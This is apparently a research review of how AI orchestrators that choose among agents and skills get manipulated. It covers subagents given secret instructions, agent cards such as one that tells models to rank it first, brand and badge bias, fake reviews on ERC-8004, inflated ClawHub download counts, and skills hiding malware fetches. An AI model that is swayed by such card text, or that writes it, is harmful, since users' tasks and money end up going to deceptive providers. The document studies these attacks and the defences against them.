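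### Hiding or attesting the labels

Mao and colleagues tested three defences with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator: hiding the labels, attesting them (checking and certifying that each subagent ran the stated model), and requiring a fresh check of the evidence before each change to the files. The table shows how harmful the final state was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels attested | Check before action |
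|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Attestation raised harm under all three harnesses, which Mao and colleagues attribute to the labels becoming more credible. The rise was substantial only under OpenCode, and the paper gives no margins of error. Across the eight measures and three harnesses, attestation improved 11 of 24 results, while hiding the labels improved 20. But hiding the labels did not reduce final harm under OpenCode or Pi, and it raised the average time per task under OpenCode from 153 to 270 seconds.

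Attestation confirmed which model a subagent ran, but the danger lay in the subagent's secret instructions. This resembles the signed but false card, because the attestation was accurate but gave the orchestrator no information about the threat. The result is a reason not to show a model a badge for something irrelevant to the risk. It provides little evidence about whether verification deters cheating, because no company was accountable for the subagents and a cheat had no future business to lose.

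### Famous sources and recommended products

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested which options 12 models chose when searching the web for products, hotels and research papers. Ten models preferred hotel listings from Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, even when the listings met the same requirements.

To isolate the effect of the name, Song and colleagues paired equally suitable items, one from a source the model preferred and one from a source it avoided. They showed the model each pair in both orders, with the true sources and with the sources swapped. In all three fields, every model chose the same text more often under the preferred name. For hotels, the gap ranged from 2.5 percentage points, which could be chance, to 24.1. For products, it ranged from 19.2 to 64.7. Assuming the model always chose one of the two items, the preferred name multiplied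 an item's odds of being chosen by 1.1 to 1.6 for hotels and by 1.5 to 4.7 for products. Both ranges are below the factor of about eight that optimised wording achieved for tools, although the tests differ in other ways.

A famous name can also lead a model to choose a worse offer. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, the typical model picked the worse item 68% of the time. When the sources were reversed, it did so 2% of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence than the swaps, because the items could differ in other ways and the same runs determined which sources counted as preferred.

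These preferences have some basis, because the preferred sources also tended to have items that met the requests well. But a model can learn such a pattern and then apply it where it doesn't hold. Song and colleagues trained three small models on choices in which an invented shop had the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop's product in 70% to 75% of cases where the two products were equally good. A model has had no chance to learn this kind of preference for a new booking company.

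A name can matter more when other facts are missing. Some models justified choosing a preferred retailer by assuming that it was cheap. When Song and colleagues added the same price to both products, the preferred retailer's share fell by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that the source had no bearing on price barely reduced this preference. An A2A card has no field for fares, so models may make similar guesses when choosing between agents.

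Endorsements can influence an agent's choice much as famous names do. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models choose among eight products with randomly assigned badges, which therefore gave no reliable information about quality. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it to about 8% or 9%. The badges also influenced choices when the models read a web page's contents as a plain data list, which is closer to how an orchestrator reads cards. All three models are from 2025.

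This undue trust is also an argument for verification, because the more a model favours Booking.com, the more an impostor gains by using its name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models have similar preferences for a source's brand name and its web addresses when the name and addresses look alike. A model might therefore extend some of its preference for a brand to a lookalike domain, though testing that would require domains the brand doesn't own.

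### A trial that could settle the dispute

None of these experiments varies both whether a company's identity is verified and whether its card is true. A selection trial could do so by giving one booking agent four different listings and testing each against the same rivals in random order:

| | True card | False card |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | a | b |
| Unverified identity | c | d |

Each letter is the share of requests that the agent wins. The difference a − c is how much an honest seller gains from verification, and b − d is how much a liar gains. Verification has made the orchestrator worse at telling true cards from false ones, as the critics fear, if (a − b) is smaller than (c − d), and better if (a − b) is larger. The researchers would also need to vary how famous the name is, so that they don't mistake the effect of fame for the effect of verification.

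Even a bias towards verified sellers could help the traveller if those sellers lie less. Suppose 10% of unverified booking agents are dishonest and 5% of verified ones are. Choosing a verified agent at random, rather than an unverified one, would halve her risk. But if the assistant checks only unverified agents' cards, and removes half of the dishonest agents and no honest ones, about 5.3% of the remaining unverified agents will be dishonest, so choosing a verified agent would barely reduce her risk.

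To test whether verified sellers lie less, researchers would have to let sellers choose whether to lie. The trial would run over many rounds, let buyers exclude cheats, and vary how hard it is for sellers to return under a new name. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation in which assistants order food from restaurants' agents, could be a starting point because fake credentials are already among the tactics its designers want to study.

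## Whether reputation scores survive fake identities

An orchestrator that chooses agents by reputation depends on the reviews coming from real customers. The agent in the earlier example, with 9 good dealings and 1 bad one, had a beta score of 0.83. If its owner opens 100 accounts and leaves a good review from each, the score rises to 110/112, or 0.98. An honest agent with no bad reviews would need good reviews from 54 real customers to score as high.

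A stricter formula would slow the owner down, but he could open more accounts. Three older papers explain why the problem is hard to fix by adjusting the formula.

### Why one score for everyone can't be safe

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur argued that one party can almost always pose as many unless a central authority vouches for identities. The exceptions require unrealistic conditions, such as all participants having about the same computing power and proving it at the same moment.

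If new identities are easy to get, a cheat can also escape a bad record, a problem Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). When anyone can return under a new name, people have good reason to distrust every newcomer, so honest newcomers suffer for what cheats have done. A fee for each new name would reduce the distrust, but it would also deter some honest people.

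Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman took up invented praise in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005). They showed that a useful score can't resist fake identities if it treats all accounts alike, which means that it depends only on the pattern of ratings and would come out the same if the accounts swapped names. In plain steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Take a market in which Example Flights has the highest score.
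2. A fraudster opens one fake account for every real account in the market, including one that plays the part of Example Flights.
3. He has the fake accounts rate each other exactly as the real ones have.
4. The market now consists of two identical halves. A rule that uses only the pattern of ratings has to give the fake Example Flights the same score as the real one.

A rule that gave every agent the same score would escape this argument, but it would be useless.

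The traveller's assistant can tell the two halves apart because it belongs to one of them. It has dealt with some of the real agents and none of the fake ones. A score computed outward from the agents it already has reason to trust can therefore resist the attack. But an agent then no longer has a single score, because assistants with different histories may rate it differently.

### Reviews on three blockchains

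ERC-8004 leaves each user to decide whose reviews to count, and opening an account costs almost nothing. Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. Owners had registered 173,473 agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that named at least one service. The three chains held about 155,000 reviews, four fifths of them on Base.

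To find fake reviewers, the researchers traced where each reviewer's account got its first coins, which it needs to pay transaction fees. They flagged accounts as a possible group if those coins came from the same source, directly or through a chain of other accounts. They then recalculated the scores without the flagged accounts' reviews.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
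| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with flagged reviews | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with only flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score without them | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

The last row covers only agents that had reviews besides the flagged ones. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, most rated agents had only flagged reviews, so removing those left them with no score.

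On Ethereum, the flagged reviews were concentrated on the agents an orchestrator would be most likely to consider. Of the 253 rated agents with a valid file and a service to offer, 205 (81%) had flagged reviews. Among the 144 of these that also had other reviews, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers deliberately inflated the scores of the most valuable agents. Another possibility is that owners who make the effort to offer a service are also more likely to arrange reviews.

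Self-praise doesn't easily explain the reviews on the other two chains. On BNB Smart Chain, a single group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of those reviews gave a score of 70. An owner trying to win customers would probably give a higher score. Removing flagged reviews there usually raised an agent's score. There is strong evidence that programs wrote these reviews in bulk, but their purpose is unclear.

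### What a better score costs

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a median cost of $0.0027 to $0.055 for pushing an agent's score past a trust threshold. The figures match those of Xiong and colleagues, who found $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. Xiong and colleagues set the threshold at 90 out of 100, and one perfect review was enough to lift the median agent over it, so each figure is the median fee for posting one review.

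An agent with more reviews costs more to move. If it has n reviews with an average of m, the number of perfect reviews that lifts the average to 90 is

k = n(90 − m) / (100 − 90)

rounded up. An agent with 10 reviews averaging 70 would need 20 perfect ones, at a cost of about 5 cents on Base or $1.10 on Ethereum.

In practice, an attacker doesn't need this many because the registry accepts numbers far outside the 0 to 100 range. The most-reviewed agent in the data had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. The registry allows such numbers because some users record other things, such as an agent's revenue in dollars, so an average over all of an agent's entries may be meaningless even when everyone is honest.

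Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and a median or trimmed average instead of a plain average. These changes would stop a single extreme review from distorting the score. But an attacker can still control a median by posting about as many reviews as everyone else combined, and at Base's price, 1,552 reviews cost $4.19. A limit on each reviewer's influence only forces the attacker to spread the reviews over more accounts.

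Among agents on Base whose incoming payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had so far received 70 cents in total. That is 259 times the cost of the attack, but too little to attract many criminals. The researchers didn't test whether any buyer lost money because of a manipulated score.

### Errors in the flags

A shared source of coins doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts. Strangers who buy their first coins from the same exchange can have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues left out smart contracts that fund accounts but don't describe doing the same for exchanges. They also don't estimate how many honest reviewers their rule flags.

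The reviews with proof of payment give reason to worry about this. On Base, the rule flagged 713 of these 770 reviews, or 92.6%, the same rate as for reviews with no evidence of a dealing. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs are worthless because nobody verifies them, but they also report that 668 of the proofs point to real payments into the escrow account of one agent marketplace. Only 57 of the 770 reviews were not flagged, so at least 611 flagged reviews refer to a real payment. Either fake customers paid real money, perhaps to agents under the same control, or the rule flagged genuine customers, which could happen if, for example, the marketplace supplied its users with their first coins.

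The rule also misses some groups. One operator on Base used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. Of those accounts, 79 never made another transaction. Xiong and colleagues found this group by tracing who ran the contract, but their main rule ignores contracts, so it would not have linked the accounts.

A separate check that doesn't depend on the flags is whether reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses. x402 is a widely used protocol that lets agents pay for online services in stablecoins, digital coins tied to a currency such as the dollar. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had made such a payment, and the other 93.8% wrote 94.9% of the reviews. Some of them may have had honest reasons for reviewing without paying, since a monitoring service can report whether an agent is online without buying anything. But a traveller who wants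 to know whether an agent delivers tickets would learn little from these reviews.

Xiong and colleagues therefore want each review to refer to a payment that others can verify. This would help only if fake payments were expensive. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that an interested party can manufacture x402 payments almost for free. An intermediary covers the transaction fee, and the blockchain doesn't show who controls either account. The owner of a booking agent could buy from himself through fake customers and get all his money back.

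### Trust that has to cross from the real network

Payments are harder to fake if the money has to go to someone the attacker doesn't control. Bazaar, a 2011 system by Post, Shah and Mislove, used this idea to limit fraud in online marketplaces, and two designs from 2026 adapt it to agents. Both designs model the market as a network in which each link's capacity is the amount of trust one participant places in another. The maximum flow from the assistant to a provider is the most trust that can pass between them without exceeding the capacity of any link.

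Suppose the traveller's assistant has dealt with a hotel agent and a rail agent, and the network looks like this:

| From | To | Capacity in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Hotel agent | 100 |
| Assistant | Rail agent | 50 |
| Hotel agent | Example Flights | 80 |
| Rail agent | Example Flights | 40 |
| Hotel agent | Fraudster's first account | 10 |
| Rail agent | Fraudster's second account | 10 |
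| Each of the fraudster's accounts | His booking agent | 1,000,000 |

Example Flights gets 80 euros of trust through the hotel agent and 40 through the rail agent, so its maximum flow is 120. The fraudster's booking agent gets only 20, because every route to it crosses one of the two 10-euro links. These links form a cut, a set of links whose removal would separate the assistant from the fraudster. The maximum flow can't exceed the total capacity of any cut.

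If the fraudster adds 1,000 accounts that trust each other with a million euros each, his booking agent still gets 20. To get 21, he has to persuade a real participant to trust one of his accounts with another euro. Under the beta formula, good reviews from the same 1,000 accounts would give a new agent a score of 0.999.

### Anduin: following the money

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses past payments as the links. If the traveller's assistant has paid a hotel agent, Anduin finds other buyers who paid the same hotel agent, then checks which booking agents they paid. A fake buyer can join this network only by paying the hotel agent real money. Ramji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a fraudulent provider's rating can't exceed what its fake buyers have spent at providers the assistant already uses.

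Plain maximum flow turned out to be a poor way to rank providers. The flow can't exceed the assistant's own past spending, so many providers reach that ceiling and tie. Ramji and colleagues therefore tried two looser versions. Suppose the assistant has paid the hotel agent $4, one other buyer has paid the hotel agent and Example Flights $8 each, and a second buyer has paid them $1 each. The three versions rate Example Flights as follows:

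- Plain maximum flow gives 4, because everything has to pass through the assistant's $4 link.
- The summed version lets each buyer use the $4 link separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.
- The amplified version doubles the link to $8 because two buyers support Example Flights, and lets them share it, which gives 8.

The data covered 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026, worth $6.1 million. Ramji and colleagues built the network from payments in the 90 days before 21 June. For 813 buyers who, over the next 30 days, paid an established provider for the first time, they checked whether each rating had put that provider first.

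The amplified version did so for 22.8% of buyers, and plain maximum flow did so for 4.8%. Collaborative filtering, which counts how many buyers with a supplier in common have also paid a provider, reached 23.2%, and ranking by total number of customers reached 3.7%. Anduin's predictions are therefore no better than those of collaborative filtering, and its advantage is that an attack costs more.

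Ramji and colleagues calculated the cheapest way for an attacker to get his provider a given rank with all 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 in total.

| Rank | Amplified version | Share of buyers' spending | Collaborative filtering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $8,259 | 20.0% | $358 | 23 |
| Top 5 | $1,661 | 4.0% | $138 | 12 |
| Top 10 | $1,145 | 2.8% | $100 | 11 |
| Top 25 | $554 | 1.3% | $50 | 11 |

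The 20% and the factor of 23 apply only to first place. If the orchestrator's model chooses from a shortlist by description, an attacker may need only a place in the top five and a flattering description. The attacker can also choose which buyers to target. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place with that buyer alone cost $291, or 2.3% of its spending.

The attack could cost even less. Ramji and colleagues count the attacker's payments to honest providers as losses, but the attacker gets hotel rooms or data in return, and a company that needs those services anyway would lose little. The proof also assumes that the assistant's existing suppliers are honest and that no real customer has paid the attacker. A booking agent that served a few dozen customers properly before starting to cheat would earn real links and make a profit while doing so.

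All the attackers were simulated and were tested against a fixed record of past payments. The accuracy test measured only whom a buyer paid next, so it doesn't show whether the service was any good. If some of the 813 buyers were themselves fake, which the findings of Ling and colleagues suggest is possible, Anduin may partly have predicted where fake buyers would send money. The researchers did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the stablecoin used for most x402 payments. Circle would benefit if agents came to rely on payment records, so a test by an outside group would be valuable.

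### AgentValve: limiting what buyers can lose

In Zhang and colleagues' system, a program on the blockchain checks whether the network links between buyer and provider can carry the payment before the traveller's assistant pays. If they can, the program makes the payment and reserves that much capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Good feedback frees the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to provider, worth as much as the payment. A complaint permanently destroys the reserved capacity.

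In the example above, if the assistant pays the fraudster's agent 15 euros, only 5 euros of capacity remain on the links that lead to him. Any other customer has to use the same links, so the 20-euro limit applies to all honest customers combined.

Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 fake accounts to networks built from real and artificial data. The amount honest buyers could lose stayed at the limit, but it grew in proportion to the number of fake accounts under two simple policies based on the number or value of good reviews. This outcome follows from the mathematics of cuts, so the experiment mainly confirms that the program works as designed.

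The limit applies at any one moment and doesn't cap total losses over time. A customer who doesn't notice a hidden surcharge may leave good feedback, which gives the agent more capacity. If the customer leaves no feedback, the system treats this as neutral after a deadline and frees the capacity for the next victim.

Dishonest buyers can also attack the network by complaining about good service. A payment may pass through several honest agents, and one complaint destroys capacity on every link along the way. If routes can have up to H links, an attacker can destroy at most H − 1 euros of trust between honest agents for each euro it has paid them. In a network built from real Ethereum transfers, with routes of up to eight links, the average loss was 3.6 euros for each euro paid.

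### Agents left without a rating

Both designs resist fake accounts by ignoring any agent they can't reach through real dealings, which also excludes many honest ones. In Anduin's data, 3,649 providers had at least two customers, but the average buyer in the test got ratings for only 381 of them, about a tenth. A new buyer gets no ratings for any provider, and a new provider has none until somebody in the reachable part of the network pays it.

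Zhang and colleagues' Ethereum network was much sparser. It linked 1,055 owners of registered agents by their past transfers, and only 1.8% of possible buyer-seller pairs had any route between them, even though the researchers generously counted every transfer as a good dealing. In a test of 100 payments between connected pairs, AgentValve let through 50 at its most permissive setting and 13 at its strictest. The payments were at most about $12 at the exchange rate in the paper, so a payment for a 300-euro ticket would have been even less likely to get through.

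The network was also fragile, since removing the most important link cut off 12% of the connected pairs. In artificial networks with about four times as many links per agent, AgentValve let through 98% to 100% of payments if it could split each payment over at least two routes. A mature market might come closer to this, but only if agents deal with a wide range of partners instead of clustering around a few large ones.

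Fees make AgentValve impractical for the smallest purchases. Approving a payment over a direct link costs between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, while the median x402 payment in Anduin's data was one cent. The fee would hardly matter for a larger purchase such as a plane ticket.

Zhang and colleagues give newcomers a start through "TrustRoots", a set of participants that everyone assumes to be honest. This brings back the central authority that Douceur thought a market would need, although it doesn't have to examine each newcomer. A new provider pays a non-refundable fee and gets a link from a TrustRoot with a capacity equal to the fee, so a fraudster gains nothing from opening 100 fake accounts unless he pays for each one. But honest companies also have to pay. A new booking agent that paid a 300-euro fee could at first take one 300-euro booking at a time from strangers, and at a margin of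 5% it would need 20 bookings to earn the fee back.

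## How common manipulation is outside the laboratory

Defenses against manipulation burden honest agents with entry fees, deposits and wrongly blocked cards. Whether these defenses are worth using now depends partly on how often anyone manipulates agent selection, which people also disagree about. Semgrep predicted in December 2025 that forged agent cards would become routine, but nearly all the attacks on agent selection described so far took place in experiments.

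Nobody has published a count of tasks that went to the wrong agent because of manipulation. The nearest substitute is a count of manipulative agent cards, though one card could mislead thousands of orchestrators or none.

### A search of 36.1 million domains

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested an agent card from each of 36.1 million registered domains listed in a March 2026 index by Common Crawl, which archives the public web. They found 310 unique valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

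Two annotators then labelled every card as benign, suspicious or malicious, using the same ten types of manipulation as SecCard. They worked separately and didn't see SecCard's verdicts.

| | Second annotator: benign | Second annotator: suspicious | Second annotator: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: benign | 277 | 6 | 0 |
| First annotator: suspicious | 4 | 22 | 0 |
| First annotator: malicious | 0 | 0 | 1 |

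They agreed on 300 of the 310 cards, or 96.8%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most cards were benign. Two people who handed out labels at random, but used each label as often as these annotators did, would have agreed on about 83.5%. Cohen's kappa (unrelated to the odds multiplier κ) corrects for this:

kappa = (0.9677 − 0.8351) / (1 − 0.8351) = 0.804

The kappa of 0.804 indicates good agreement, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. After settling their ten disagreements by discussion, the annotators had labeled 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

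The search covered only one public way of finding agents, so it missed cards in private registries and cards at other paths, probably including those on subdomains. Rijo explains that A2A also lets a provider reserve a fuller card for logged-in clients.

The annotators judged only the text of the cards, so they couldn't have spotted capability cloaking.

One malicious card is also too few to give a reliable rate. If the 310 cards were a random sample of all agent cards, the true share of malicious ones could be anywhere from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 56. They aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

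### Why other counts differ

APIs.io, a directory of programming interfaces, found more cards in a narrower search. According to its *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, 421 providers in its network serve a card, and 258 of those cards conform to version 1.0 of A2A. Another 124 fail at least one important check, and 36 are still at an old path that current clients don't check.

The directory covered companies that already offer services to other software, and these companies are much more likely than the average website to have an agent card. Its total also included faulty and misplaced cards, while Guirao Aguilera and colleagues counted only valid ones.

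Even the 258 and the 310 aren't comparable, because the two groups seem to have tested for different things. APIs.io fails cards that use the field `supportedInterfaces` where it expects `additionalInterfaces`. But version 1.0 requires `supportedInterfaces`, so a card that correctly follows it could fail. Ten of the first 14 conformant cards on the APIs.io list have a 0.3 version number, which suggests its test follows the older layout.

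Other adoption figures are counts of companies. A caption in Rijo's November 2026 article on A2A gives the number of AI firms using the protocol as 5 of 22, a share that depends heavily on the choice of firms. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organisations roughly tripled in a year, but a company can support A2A, or use it internally, without publishing a card.

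Some directories had no A2A agents. PPC Land (2026) reported in March that the advertising industry's IAB Tech Lab had ten agents in its registry, all using MCP.

### One malicious card and many boastful ones

The malicious card is the one mentioned earlier, for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein. The card states that Einstein should be the top recommendation, and also claims 94.7% accuracy and the widest protocol support in the industry.

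Einstein seems to have a purpose beyond deceiving orchestrators. A QuickNode listing shows an ERC-8004 registration that points to the same card and advertises market analysis and autonomous trading. This doesn't prove that the business is honest, but the label "malicious" refers only to the card's attempt to influence which agent an orchestrator chooses. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues report no victims.

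The annotators found it much harder to agree on boasting. All ten of their disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious. They initially agreed on only 22 of the 32 cards that at least one of them called suspicious. The headline figure depends heavily on whether suspicious cards are counted, since 0.3% of the cards were malicious but 9% were malicious or suspicious.

A card's text often isn't enough to show whether the card is manipulative. One card in the APIs.io catalogue describes a website-auditing agent as the only scanner that checks a site's readiness for MCP. That is useful information unless it is false, in which case it gives the agent an unfair advantage.

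Whether a boast counts as selection manipulation also depends on its effect. The same boast might change one model's choice but not another's, so an annotator couldn't decide from the agent card alone.

A registry could still ban sentences like Einstein's, which tell the reader whom to choose and give no information about the agent, and it could ask for evidence behind specific figures. Vague praise is harder to police, but the registry could withhold it from the model, as Wang proposes for tools.

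Lawmakers may instead base their rules on whether someone paid for a recommendation. *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks* (Rijo, 2026) reports an EU proposal on disclosing paid recommendations, with fines of up to 6% of global turnover. Such a rule could apply if a booking company paid the maker of a traveller's assistant to favour its agent. It would probably not apply if the company praised itself on its own agent card, because nobody would have paid for the recommendation.

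### How many orchestrators choose among strangers

An unknown company's flattering agent card can do little harm if orchestrators choose only from approved agents. No published figure shows how many orchestrators are limited in this way, but one company's detailed account suggests that A2A can be useful without open search.

*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, by Rachel Neriya Schifter and published by the Agentic AI Foundation, describes Buzz, an assistant that the cloud data company Eon built to answer questions about a customer's business data. A root agent picks a specialist for each question. About twenty specialists run in the same service as the root agent and don't need A2A. Eon uses the protocol for two of its own agents that had to run elsewhere and for agents that customers build.

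A customer's administrator adds an agent by pasting in its address and login details. Buzz then fetches the agent's card, imports its skills and can send it the next question. A stranger can't get an agent onto the list just by publishing a card.

The wording of the card still matters, because Buzz turns it into a tool description that the root agent reads when choosing which agent to use. An approved agent with an exaggerated card could take questions away from a better specialist. Eon added a switch that can stop the root agent from choosing a particular agent on its own, though users can still ask for that agent by name.

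Indirect evidence also suggests that open selection is rare. A partner at the consultancy Emerton Data says in TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards* that companies are still building agents for single tasks. Emerton Data itself uses MCP heavily but A2A much less.

Digiday's *AI is changing programmatic buying faster than who controls it* describes a 2026 survey of Europe's digital advertising industry. Of 47 respondents, 36 either had no agentic system in everyday use or had one that people directed or planned with. The sample is small, and an agent that works unsupervised may not be choosing among unfamiliar agents.

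Sellers can also refuse to deal with agents. According to Rijo, United Airlines has rewritten its contract to bar AI agents from buying tickets. If other airlines do the same, a traveller's assistant will have fewer booking agents, both honest and dishonest, to choose from.

### Tests and attacks in skill marketplaces

Attackers have had more opportunity in skill marketplaces. Most documented cases come from ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for an agent called OpenClaw. Researchers' tests there are easy to confuse with real attacks.

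The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told The Stack that he had raised his own skill's download count to more than 4,000. The marketplace didn't check whether the same person was downloading it repeatedly. The skill was a test of how easily someone could spread a backdoor, but Coinlive reported it as a real Trojan that had stolen keys and caused financial losses. A count of incidents based on news stories could therefore include tests mistaken for real attacks.

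Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a similar flaw in the download count, which also affects a skill's place in ClawHub's search results. According to Rankiteo's *ClawHub Vulnerability Lets Attackers Manipulate Rankings to Reach #1*, Silverfort's researchers used fake downloads to push an Outlook skill to first place in its category within days. Users and agents then installed it 3,900 times, and it sent basic identity data to the researchers' server.

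This is the closest parallel to manipulated agent selection outside a laboratory. When OpenClaw agents had to find the best tool for a job such as managing email, they consulted the rankings and favoured the skill because of its downloads. Rankiteo gives no figure for how many installations came from agents rather than people.

Real attackers have published malicious skills in large numbers:

- *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills, or about 1 in 630.
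- *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 on ClawHub by hand. This total includes copies, because attackers often republish a skill under new names and authors.
- *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 from ClawHub. Of these, 607 required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before the skill would do its supposed job.

These counts may overlap, so their sum may be too high. *MalSkillBench* also traces its collection to a few large campaigns and describes most of it as familiar software supply-chain abuse in a new setting. The attackers needed someone to install their skills, but the harm came from malware rather than a manipulated ranking.

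JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* examines the omnicogg skill, which relied more on a false description. The publisher advertised it as a single tool for connecting to many services, but the package had no code that could do this and contained a hidden command that fetched a program from an outside server. The skill had more than 5,000 downloads in under three weeks, although O'Reilly's test shows that ClawHub download counts may not reflect real users.

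ClawHub added automatic scanners after researchers published reports of malicious campaigns in February 2026. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the scanners hadn't blocked, two of which stole data from Macs. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

In these marketplaces, the clearest cases of manipulated rankings come from researchers' tests. The clearest real attacks used plausible listings to hide malware. The bulk reviews on blockchains that use ERC-8004 are stronger evidence of manipulated scores in real use, though their purpose is often unclear.

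### A small risk or an early market

The low counts could mean that manipulated agent selection is a minor problem. Only one of 310 public cards was malicious, nobody has reported a victim, and companies like Eon choose from approved agents. Criminals can already reach agents with ordinary malware, so they may have little reason to learn to write persuasive cards.

The same counts could also mean the market is too young to attract many criminals. Anthropic added skills to Claude Code, its coding agent, in about October 2025, and researchers were reporting malicious campaigns on ClawHub by February 2026. Attackers might turn to agent cards just as quickly once orchestrators regularly buy from unfamiliar companies.

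The early-market explanation for the low counts seems more convincing, because few orchestrators appear to give an unknown attacker a chance to win a task. It doesn't show that attacks will become common, and it gives a company with a short list of approved agents little reason to buy expensive defences today.

Counting bad listings again next year wouldn't show how common manipulation is, partly because some of the worst listings disappear before anyone counts them. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) excluded 7,353 skills, 17.3% of those it first found, because their repositories no longer existed. If 1 in 50 of these skills was malicious, the study missed about 147 malicious skills.

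Listings also differ in how many people they reach. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 skills, excluded unused ones because they expose no one. Einstein's card might have attracted no tasks, or it might have attracted most of the crypto tasks that orchestrators assigned.

A total number of incidents would be hard to interpret because it depends partly on how often assistants choose among unfamiliar agents. If travellers' assistants made a million bookings a year, 1% of those bookings involved a choice among unfamiliar agents, and manipulation decided 5% of those choices, there would be 500 manipulated bookings. If the share involving unfamiliar agents rose to 50%, there would be 25,000, even though the attackers' success rate had not changed.

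A better measurement would start with orchestrators' choices. Companies could record which cards the model read and which agent it picked, then give independent auditors a random sample. The auditors would check the agents' claims, replace each description with a neutral statement of the facts, and run the choice again several times in random order. If the model then usually picked a different agent, the original wording had probably changed the result. The auditors would still have to judge whether the seller had deliberately misled the model.

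If auditors checked 3,000 choices among unfamiliar agents and found no manipulation, the true rate would very probably be below 0.1%. They would need to repeat the audit as more money passed through open selection, and report choices from approved lists separately. If the rate stayed low, that would support the view that the risk is small. If it rose with the money at stake, that would support the view that manipulation is rare only because the market is still young.
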